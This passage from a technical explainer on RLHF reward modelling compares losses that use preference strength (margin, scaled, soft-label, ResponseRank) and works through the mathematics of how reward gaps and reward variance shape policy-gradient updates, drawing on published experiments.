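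Suppose an annotator makes three choices, taking 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives these comparisons gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The probability of the correct ranking is:

[e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1)] × [e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5 + 1)] × [e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1)] ≈ 0.16

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e^0 = 1. The loss is about 1.8. If the reward model instead gave the fastest choice a gap of 0.5 and the slowest a gap of 1.7, the probability would fall to 0.04 and the loss would rise to 3.3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because the gaps are the same three numbers.

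If a group contains only one comparison, the probability is e^s / (e^s + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with comparisons that don't.

Grouping judgements by annotator can put a medical comparison and a spelling comparison in the same ranking, which gives the model information about their relative strength that ordinal labels lack. Grouping by subject as well would remove some distortions, but would stop the method from directly comparing the strength of medical and spelling preferences.

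Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method by training reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref. They used one annotator's choice as the label for each pair and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Training method | Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank | Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| ResponseRank | One annotator's "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
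| ResponseRank | Random order | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank | Response time | 47.2 |

The small gain from stated strength could be due to chance. Stated strength had only two levels, so a ranking could contain at most two comparisons. A third of comparisons had no partner to be ranked with, so they received the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength, so a bad signal can do harm. Even when agreement was used to measure strength, shuffling half of the values lowered the score below the Bradley-Terry result, although shorter rankings were less affected.

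On test pairs from MultiPref itself, random rankings raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%. The ranking loss evidently helps prevent overfitting even when the rankings contain no information about strength, so an improvement on data similar to the training data is weak evidence that a strength signal works.

Kaufmann and colleagues also used the agreement scores directly as target probabilities for the Bradley-Terry model, instead of treating each label as a certain win. Their two versions changed the RewardBench 2 score by +0.5 and −0.4 points, and neither change was significant. This is evidence against the idea that agreement helps only by marking which labels are reliable, because the target probabilities contained that information too. However, the ranking loss may make better use of the same information, so the result doesn't rule the idea out.

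Measuring preference strength by annotator agreement also requires more annotations. ResponseRank matched the full Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so the total was 2.8 times as high. The method is efficient if a developer already has several annotations per pair, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the best use of a new annotation budget.

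### Testing whether a model has learned strength

RewardBench 2 tests only indirectly whether reward models capture preference strength, because it doesn't compare reward gaps with known preference strengths. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the better response higher, can't measure this either. Suppose three responses have true utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10. It orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But its gap between the first two responses is 9 when the true difference is 1, and its gap between the last two is 1 when the true difference is 9.

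To detect this kind of error, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the correlation they used in the simulations described earlier. They call it the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) and define it over random pairs of items:

PDC = Corr(|u(x) − u(x′)|, |û(x) − û(x′)|)

Here u is the true utility, û is the model's score, and the ideal value is 1. In the example above, the PDC is about −0.3 despite the perfect accuracy.

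Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change the PDC. This is an advantage over squared error, which would penalise a model whose gaps were all twice as large as they should be, and over tests of predicted win rates, which also depend on the scale of the scores. But the PDC does not measure the direction of preferences, so a model that reversed every preference but got the sizes of the gaps right would still score 1. Researchers therefore need to report it alongside accuracy.

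Simulations of ResponseRank show how the two measures can differ. Each used 50 training comparisons and varied the speed of the simulated annotators. When choices and response times followed the drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank raised the PDC from 0.50 to 0.56 and accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. When choices had Bradley-Terry noise and response times were less noisy, the PDC rose from 0.53 to 0.68 and accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8%. Without grouping, the PDC in the second simulation was 0.38, lower than when response times were ignored.

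The PDC requires true utilities, which nobody has for human preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a full dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when testing models trained on smaller parts of it. That would show how quickly a method approaches the Bradley-Terry scores, but not whether those scores are right. For language models, each pair should consist of two responses to the same prompt, because otherwise the PDC would depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

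## How does a reward model learn from preference strength?

A strength label affects a reward model only through the loss. Let g be the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and let s be the annotators' grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Each comparison moves the model's parameters in proportion to

push × [∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected)]

where ∇r is the direction that raises a response's score fastest, and the push is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to g. A positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it. The bracket doesn't depend on the loss. Using strength can therefore change only how hard a comparison pushes, and whether the push ever reverses.

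| Loss | Formula | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | −log σ(g) | 1 − σ(g) |
| Margin | −log σ(g − s) | 1 − σ(g − s) |
| Scaled | −s · log σ(g) | s · [1 − σ(g)] |
| Soft label | −q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g) | q − σ(g) |
| Regression on the difference | (g − s)² | 2(s − g) |

In the soft-label loss, q is a probability that the developer assigns to the observed choice, closer to 1 for stronger preferences. For a pair graded 3, with a soft label of 0.95, the pushes are:

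| Loss | Gap of −1 (wrong order) | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 2.19 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Regression | 8 | 4 | −2 |

The margin loss sets a soft minimum for the gap between two responses' scores. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives the same loss (0.69) and the same push to widen the gap (0.5) as a gap of zero under the standard loss. As the gap grows further, the push weakens but never reverses. With margins, the win rate can also no longer be read directly from the gap. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and grade every choice 3, whichever response they prefer, standard training settles at a gap of 1 and margin training at about 3.5.

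The scaled loss weights each pair by its grade, so a pair graded 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair graded 1. Wang and colleagues, who proposed this loss in their HelpSteer2 work, therefore compare it to repeated sampling. If no labels conflict, the gap between the two responses' rewards can keep growing whatever the grade, and a higher grade only makes it grow faster. When labels conflict, the weights affect the gap's final size. If half the annotators say A is much better (3) and half say B is slightly better (1), the standard loss gives a gap of 0, while the scaled loss gives log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of A.

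Soft labels and regression both set a target gap. A soft label of 0.95 sets the target at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, close to the regression target of 3. The soft-label push is always smaller than 1, while the regression push grows with the distance from the target, so a few extreme labels can dominate training under regression. In the earlier example, where a medical correction was worth 100 and a style fix 0.2, the regression pushes from a gap of zero would be 200 and 0.4. A soft label for the medical correction would have to be within 10^−43 of 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic would round it to exactly 1, which turns the loss back into the standard one.

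The best loss depends partly on the grade. "Much better" is the top of the scale, so it covers everything from a clear improvement to a life-saving one. A margin lets the reward gaps for these pairs grow, while regression pulls them all back towards 3. For "slightly better", regression has the advantage. If a spelling fix already has a gap of 4, regression shrinks it, while the standard, margin and scaled losses all continue to widen it, however weakly.

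### When strong and slight preferences conflict

The losses can also disagree about which response should score higher. Suppose a simple reward model has one weight for extra detail and cannot tell prompts apart. On one prompt annotators find the detailed answer much better (3), and on two others they find the shorter answer slightly better (1 each). If the grades are real quantities, detail is worth 3 − 2 = 1 in total, so the weight should be positive. Minimising each loss over the three comparisons gives:

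| Loss | Score gap in favour of detail |
|---|---|
| Standard | −0.69 |
| Margin | −1.03 |
| Scaled | 0.41 |
| Soft label (0.95 and 0.73) | −0.01 |
| Regression | 0.33 |

The standard loss counts each comparison equally, so two slight preferences against detail outweigh one strong preference for it. Adding margins makes the result worse. Each comparison's gradient on the reward difference still can't exceed 1, so the two slight preferences still prevail, and their margins widen the reward gap against detail. The scaled loss and regression both favour detail because they let the strong preference outweigh the two slight ones.

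A large language model can usually distinguish the prompts and learn when detail helps, so real conflicts should be milder than in this example. But the example shows that a margin and a weight use the same label differently. A margin affects how far apart two scores should be, while a weight affects which comparisons the model satisfies when it can't satisfy them all.

### The Llama 2 margin

Meta introduced the margin loss for language-model preferences with Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The team tried two sets of margins for these grades, a small set from 1 down to 0 and a large set from 3 down to 0. According to the Llama 2 paper, margins improved accuracy mainly on pairs whose responses clearly differed, while the larger margins reduced accuracy on pairs of similar responses.

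The team also found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, larger margins more strongly. This happens because a margin keeps pushing scores apart after standard training has almost stopped. At a gap of 4, a margin of 3 still pushes about 15 times as hard as standard training, as the table above shows. The team saw this as a reason to work on calibrating rewards, because reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed.

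### The HelpSteer2 comparison

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the standard, margin and scaled losses on the same data. They argued for the scaled loss by comparing loss values. When the model correctly orders a pair graded 3 with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worried that such a high margin loss might drive the model away from a correct prediction.

This argument is weak because the model learns from the slope of the loss, not its height. At that gap, the two losses push almost equally hard, at 0.88 and 0.81, and both widen the gap. The losses differ more clearly when the model makes a bad mistake. At a gap of −3, the margin loss pushes with a force of 0.998 for a pair graded 3 and 0.982 for a pair graded 1, so it treats a serious error almost the same as a trivial one. The scaled loss pushes with forces of 2.86 and 0.95 for the same pairs.

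They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs and tested its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Some runs started from the ordinary language model, and others from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

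The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before this further training. The standard loss lowered the score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7 points.

That helpfulness model did not use regression on the difference. It predicted each response's own rating, from 0 to 4. If its errors on two responses are e₁ and e₂, the total squared error is

e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ − e₂)² + ½(e₁ + e₂)²

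The first term is the squared error in the reward gap, so fitting the ratings includes fitting their difference. The second term fixes the overall level of the scores on each prompt, which comparisons don't determine. This makes a single score meaningful, so a developer can, for example, discard every response rated below 3. By contrast, the team's best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

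It is unclear whether differences of about one point are large enough to trust. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If two models made independent errors, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The real figure is probably lower because the models fail on many of the same tasks, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. The team also tried three learning rates for each loss, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score. This procedure was the same for every loss, so it doesn't obviously favour the scaled one, but choosing the best of up to 12 results on the test itself means that every score in the table partly reflects luck.

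The team later learned that 42 of its prompts each shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt, so it removed them and retrained the best scaled model. The score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The removed prompts made up less than 1% of the data, but the drop erased more than half of the 0.7-point advantage over the margin loss. The cause could have been leaked test material or ordinary variation between training runs.

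Scores in individual categories also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. When training started from the language model, margins raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. The scaled loss improved scores on safety and the harder chat questions but lowered reasoning to 96.0. The scaled loss ranked first from both starting points, which is modest evidence in its favour, and the evidence that margins help is weaker.

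Even a reliable advantage would not show that the scaled model had learned preference strength, because RewardBench checks only the order of scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the advantage could instead come from reducing the influence of wrong labels, since annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones and the scaled loss gives slight preferences less weight. Their data-cleaning experiments are consistent with this. When they put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, the score fell by one point, about as much as it rose when they switched from the standard loss to the scaled one.

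They also tried the scaled loss on pairs whose grades came from subtracting one helpfulness rating from the other. When training started from the helpfulness model, this scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 when annotators graded pairs by comparing the responses directly. The direct comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings lack, though again the difference is under a point.

### What HelpSteer3 added

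In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the scaled loss because of the results of the 2024 comparison, which they did not repeat. Their new dataset has more than 40,000 pairs of responses, graded on the same scale as before, and covers science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Their best reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests of whether a model prefers correct responses. These scores were about ten points above the previous best results.

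Most of that improvement came from the new data, which was larger and more varied, rather than from the loss. The same language model, trained with the same scaled loss on the older HelpSteer2 comparisons, scored 77.3% and 68.6%.

The paper also questions RewardBench, the test used in the 2024 comparison. It calls the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, partly because the best ones score above 95% and partly because superficial clues give away some answers. In the mathematics questions, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions mark their final answers in different formats. The 2024 team's best model, which combined the scaled loss with a further adjustment to its weights, scored 94.1 on RewardBench. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, it scored 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing.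 A one-point difference between losses on RewardBench could easily reflect superficial clues.

In the new data, grades also differed between annotation companies, which makes them harder to use as weights. Annotators from one company, who handled the general, scientific and programming prompts, most often called a response "better". Those from a second company, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave more slight preferences and near-ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the training was the cause, the scaled loss would give the first company's comparisons more weight even where the real preferences were equally strong.

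### Margins without strength labels

A margin doesn't have to come from annotators. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, calculate one from the reward model itself. Their aim was to judge chatbots that play fictional characters, where expert labels are expensive. A reward model built from a language model can still estimate how probable a piece of text is, and the Act-Adaptive Margin compares these estimates for the two responses:

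M = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

Here π is the probability that the model's text-generating part assigns to a response. The loss is −log σ(g − M), plus a small term that trains the model to keep predicting text well. M is positive when the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the gap g between their scores must then be larger to reach the same loss. When the rejected response is more probable, M is negative and a smaller gap is enough. At a gap of zero, an M of 3 gives a push of 0.95 and an M of −3 gives a push of only 0.05, so the model learns little from labels that contradict the probabilities it assigns.

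Fang and colleagues describe the margin M as the model's confidence in the label, which is different from preference strength. Language models generally find misspelled text improbable, so a rejected response with several typos could produce a large margin. A fluent response that recommends a dangerous dose could be nearly as probable as the correct one, so the margin would be small. The formula also sums the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so a long rejected response tends to increase the margin whatever its quality.

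The method nevertheless improved accuracy. On whether a character's replies fitted its background, agreement with human labels rose from 56.5% with the standard loss to 65.0% with the margin, and to 68.6% when the text-prediction term was added. For how engaging the character was, the figures were 55.1%, 61.5% and 66.4%. The standard model was a weak baseline, scoring only 51–52% on characters absent from its training data, which is close to guessing.

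In a more general test, the team trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. For one of these models, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to supply the margins.

| Source of margin | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard loss) | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | 90.5 | 68.1 |

GPT-4o's margins helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt slightly on the other, much like the human-labelled margins in the HelpSteer2 comparison. The Act-Adaptive Margin did better on both benchmarks, but over half of its RewardBench gain came from the reasoning category, where some answers can be guessed from formatting. A margin based on text probability may be particularly sensitive to formatting. On JudgeBench, the Act-Adaptive Margin's mathematics score fell from 85.7 to 75.0, while its coding score rose from 59.5 to 66.7.

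### Learning a distribution of ratings

The methods so far give each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a language model to give each response a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The model reads a response, and the training code takes the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The average rating serves as the reward. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response receives the higher rating:

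P(chosen higher) = Σᵢ p_chosen(i) · P(rejected rating < i)

Moving a small amount of the chosen response's probability, ε, from rating k to rating k + 1 increases the chance of a correct ordering by ε · p_rejected(k). For example, if the rejected response has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, moving ten percentage points of the chosen response's probability from 4 to 5 raises the chance of a correct ordering by six points. Moving them from 5 to 6 raises it by four points, and moving them from 6 to 7 doesn't change it, because the rejected response never gets a 6.

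The loss therefore stops decreasing once the two distributions no longer overlap. Scores of 6 and 5, each predicted with certainty, give the same loss as scores of 9 and 1, so comparisons alone still don't determine how large the gap should be. But a distribution can represent uncertainty that a single score can't, such as when half of the annotators would rate a response 2 and the other half 8.

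Quality labels for each response give the ratings more meaning. Bad responses should be rated from 1 to 3, normal ones from 4 to 6, and good ones from 7 to 9. If the model's ratings stay within these ranges, a good response beats a bad one by at least 4 points but may beat a normal one by only 1. With these ranges alone, the loss would be the same whether a good response was rated 7 or 9. The final version, Region Flooding Tuning, therefore extends the permitted combinations of ratings so that higher ratings for the chosen response and lower ones for the rejected response still reduce the loss. The model learns preference strength indirectly, from the labels for each response, and no gap can exceed 8 points.

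The researchers compared their method with a Bradley-Terry loss "with margin", but their formula multiplies the loss by the "margin" instead of subtracting it from the gap, so it is actually the scaled loss. They took the idea from INF-ORM, a reward model from 2024 that used GPT-4o to grade preferences and assigned values of 1, 3 and 10 to "slightly better", "better" and "much better". At these values, the two formulas can give very different results. For a pair with a value of 10 and a gap of 4, multiplying the loss gives a push of 0.18, so the pair has little further effect on training. Subtracting 10 from the gap would give a push of almost 1, and the scores would have to move another six points apart before it fell to 0.5. Results for such "margins" are therefore evidence about the effect of weighting pairs, not of setting a minimum gap.

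The comparison used role-playing conversations and models built from Qwen2.5-7B. One set of models learned only from role-play data, and another also learned from general comparisons without quality labels. The figures are the percentage of test pairs each model ordered correctly.

| Loss | Role-play data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Scaled (called "margin") | 71.0 | 75.3 |
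| Rating distribution | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Rating distribution with quality levels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

On the mixed data, the scaled loss beat the plain rating distribution and came within half a point of the version with quality levels. That version had a larger lead on measures such as whether the top-scoring response was a "good" one, but it was trained on those same categories.

On four general benchmarks, quality levels lowered the average score slightly for three of the four model sizes and raised it by 0.7 points for the largest. The researchers suspect the labels were the problem, because an AI system assigned most of them with only simple manual correction. Predicting a distribution of ratings helped without quality levels. With a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the new loss with the standard one lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. That gain came from training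 on ordinary comparisons, so it isn't evidence about preference strength.

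## How does a reward gap shape a policy update?

In the last stage of RLHF, the reward gaps between responses affect the size and direction of each update to the policy's parameters. The update also depends on how often the policy already produces each response, and for rare responses this can matter more than the gap.

### The policy gradient

Without the KL penalty, the aim on a single prompt x is to maximise the expected reward V. This is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward:

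V = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

The gradient of V, written ∇V, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises V fastest. The reward model stays fixed during this stage, so only the probabilities change:

∇V = Σ ∇π(y|x) · r(x, y)

Nobody can list every possible response, so developers estimate this sum from responses sampled from the policy. To do so, they have to rewrite it as an average weighted by π. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so they can replace ∇π with π · ∇log π, a step that Lambert calls the log-derivative trick:

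∇V = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

In words, the algorithm samples a response, finds the direction that raises its log-probability fastest, multiplies that direction by the reward, and averages over many samples. Developers usually subtract a baseline b from the reward first:

∇V = E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy but doesn't change its average. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is Σ∇π = ∇1 = 0, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives 0. The expected update therefore depends only on the gaps between rewards.

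### Two possible responses

Suppose the policy has only two possible responses to a prompt, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. It stores a number for each, called a logit, and turns the logits θ_A and θ_B into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does when it chooses its next word:

p = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

Raising A's logit changes log p at a rate of 1 − p, and changes log(1 − p) at a rate of −p. Weighting each response by its probability and reward gives the gradient for A's logit:

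p · r(A) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · r(B) · (−p) = p(1 − p) · [r(A) − r(B)]

The gradient for B's logit has the same size and the opposite sign. The update is therefore proportional to the reward gap multiplied by p(1 − p). This second factor is largest, at 0.25, when the responses are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero when the policy nearly always gives the same one.

A large reward gap can produce a small update if the policy rarely gives the better response. In the running example, the gap is 100 for a medical correction and 0.2 for a style fix. If the policy gives the correct medical answer once in 10,000 attempts, the push towards it is about 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. If it makes the style fix half the time, the push is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. The push towards the style fix is five times as large, although its gap is 500 times smaller.

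The same formula shows how long learning takes. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, raising the better response from a low probability p to 50% takes a time of (L + sinh L) / gap, where L = log[(1 − p) / p] and sinh L = (e^L − e^(−L)) / 2. Only the ratios between the times below are meaningful.

| Starting probability of the better response | Push per unit of gap | Time to reach 50%, gap of 1 | Time to reach 50%, gap of 10 |
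|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 506 | 51 |

A gap ten times as large makes up for a response that is roughly ten times as rare.

### Three possible responses

With two responses, the gap changes only the size of the update, because the better response always goes up and the worse one down. With three or more, it can also change the direction. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward:

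∂V/∂θ_k = π(k) · [r(k) − V]

The update therefore pushes a response upwards only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose three responses are equally likely, and the reward model ranks them in the same order in each row below.

| Rewards | Average | Push on the worst | Push on the middle one | Push on the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 3.67 | −1.22 | −0.89 | +2.11 |
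| 0, 9, 10 | 6.33 | −2.11 | +0.89 | +1.22 |

The second row might describe a medical question with two dangerous answers, one of them better written, and one correct answer. Training should make both dangerous answers rarer, and it does. In the third row, one answer is dangerous, one is correct but misspelled, and one is correct and well written, so training should favour both correct answers. A reward model that scored these three answers 0, 1 and 10 would rank them correctly, and so have 100% accuracy, but it would train the policy to avoid the misspelled correct answer.

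These are only the first updates. In the first row, the average reward rises above 1 as soon as the best response becomes more common, and the probability of the middle response then starts to fall too. If training continued forever without a KL penalty, the policy would eventually give the best response every time in all three cases. Real runs stop much earlier, so the reward gaps affect the policy that users get.

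### Prompts with large gaps

So far the policy has had separate logits for every prompt. In a language model, all prompts share parameters, and each update averages the gradients from a batch of prompts. A prompt with large reward gaps therefore has more influence on what the model learns overall.

Suppose raising a single parameter makes detailed answers more likely on every prompt, and detailed and short answers start out equally likely. On a medical prompt, the detailed answer has a reward 100 higher than the short one. On each of several style prompts, the short answer has a reward 0.2 higher. The medical prompt pushes the parameter up by 25, and each style prompt pushes it down by 0.05, so it would take 500 style prompts to balance the medical one.

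When reward gaps match what people care about, a developer should want prompts with large gaps to dominate the policy update. But a reward model can also give a large gap to a trivial feature that is easy to recognise, and prompts with that feature then gain the same influence.

The optimiser doesn't correct the imbalance. Adam, the standard choice, rescales the whole batch's update, so each prompt's share stays about the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times s^(2/3), where s is the standard deviation of the rewards over the policy's responses. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit falls by a factor of 100, however poor the responses are. The same limit applies to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, at the start of each iteration.

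Experiments tested this on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5, which were small even then. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which the model's outputs all scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning with Adam had little effect on the outputs for those inputs, while ordinary training on example answers improved them much more.

Some kinds of text can produce larger gradients than others even when the reward gap is the same, because the gradient multiplies the reward term by ∇log π. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* by training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on equally sampled mixtures of tasks. Programs checked the answers, so no human preferences were involved, and group normalisation put the rewards for each prompt on a common scale.

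The gradients still differed widely between tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, squared gradients were up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics (up to 5.7 times without squaring), yet arithmetic improved least during the second half of training. Within each task, larger advantages came with larger gradients, but the same advantage could produce very different gradients on different tasks. A reward gap therefore indicates a comparison's influence reasonably well among similar prompts, but less well across subjects as different as medicine and spelling.

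Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, by as much as 3.7 percentage points. The tasks that contributed most to the updates were not, in general, the ones where extra training helped most.

### The KL penalty and the final odds

The KL penalty gives the policy somewhere to stop. The full objective for one prompt is the expected value of an adjusted reward:

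r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

With two responses, the gradient for A's logit becomes

p(1 − p) · [gap − β · c]

where c is the increase in the logarithm of A's odds over B since training began. At first c is zero and the whole gap counts. As A becomes more common, the penalty uses up more of the gap, and the push reaches zero when c = gap / β. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the best policy's odds:

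π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x)] · exp(gap / β)

The same formula holds for every pair when there are many responses. If it failed for one pair, moving a little probability from one response to the other would improve the objective. With β = 0.5, the results for a two-response prompt are:

| Reward gap | A's odds multiplied by | Final share of A, starting at 50% | Final share of A, starting at 1% |
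|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 98% | 36% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Adding 1 to the reward gap multiplies the odds by 7.4. Small errors in the scores can therefore greatly change the final policy, especially when β is low.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that labellers prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the best policy under the formula also gives the preferred response 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 the share rises to 88%, so a β below 1 makes the policy favor the preferred response more often than the labellers did.

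In the three-response example, different reward gaps also produce different policies. With β = 5 and equal starting probabilities, the middle response ends with a probability of 33% for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, 13% for rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and 42% for rewards of 0, 9 and 10.

These calculations unrealistically assume that the policy can choose its probabilities freely on every prompt and that training continues until the policy settles. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, a gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about 485 million, and training normally stops long before the odds change that much. In practice, how quickly a reward gap moves the policy often matters more than where the policy would settle.

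### Why low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this speed. They measure the gaps that a policy actually encounters by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between two responses sampled independently from the policy:

Var = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

For two possible responses, the reward variance is p(1 − p) · gap², where p is the policy's probability of writing one of them and the gap is the difference between their rewards. The variance can therefore be low because the reward model gives similar scores to responses of very different quality, or because it separates good from bad clearly only among responses that the policy almost never writes.

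Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. For the expected reward to rise by a chosen amount, training needs at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The minimum time scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, where the average is over the training prompts at the start of the run. Cutting this average by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. If every reward gap became ten times smaller, the variance would be 100 times smaller and the minimum time 4.6 times as long. For a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every response to every prompt, the power is −1/2, so the same change in the gaps would make the minimum time ten times as long.

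The proof starts from the 2023 result that low variance means a small gradient, but a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the objective is flat around the starting policy and the parameters can move only slowly. Since the policy's behaviour hardly changes at first, any measure of quality, including what people really want, can also improve only slowly.

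The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also gives only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If that sensitivity grew a lot during training, it could make up for low variance.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

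Accuracy and reward variance are independent, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three equally likely responses have true values of 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which orders every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 2, which reverses the first two. Training with either model makes the best response more likely, but the update toward that response is 100 times as large with the second model.

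Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for tabular policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality takes arbitrarily long to improve, and another reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly but improves true quality quickly. With 100 possible responses, the second model may order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs (2%) correctly. Quality still improves quickly because the model scores one very good response far above all the others. The improvement takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of that response, as in the two-response table above.

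This proves that such models exist, though nobody would build either one deliberately. It doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. According to the full theorem, almost any level of accuracy is compatible with both fast and slow learning. Accuracy also protects against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Another theorem in the paper shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. If a reward model gives one response a high score and all the others the same low score, the policy learns quickly when it sometimes writes the high-scoring response. When it almost never does, every sample gets the same score and the policy has nothing to learn from. Ranking reward models on a fixed benchmark can't reveal this dependence.

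The size of the gaps matters less for other ways of using a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer leaves the policy unchanged, generates several responses, and gives the user the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters in this method, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Experiments with real reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a simulated human judge, treating its scores as the truth, and trained five reward models on comparisons it labelled. The share of training prompts paired with responses written by the policy ranged from 100% to 0% across the five models. The remaining prompts used responses from the UltraFeedback dataset.

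A sixth reward model used the judge's own scores, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. Its ranking was perfect, but on those prompts the gaps between its rewards were close to zero. The policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model called Pythia-2.8B, was trained for six epochs with β = 0.05.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
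|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
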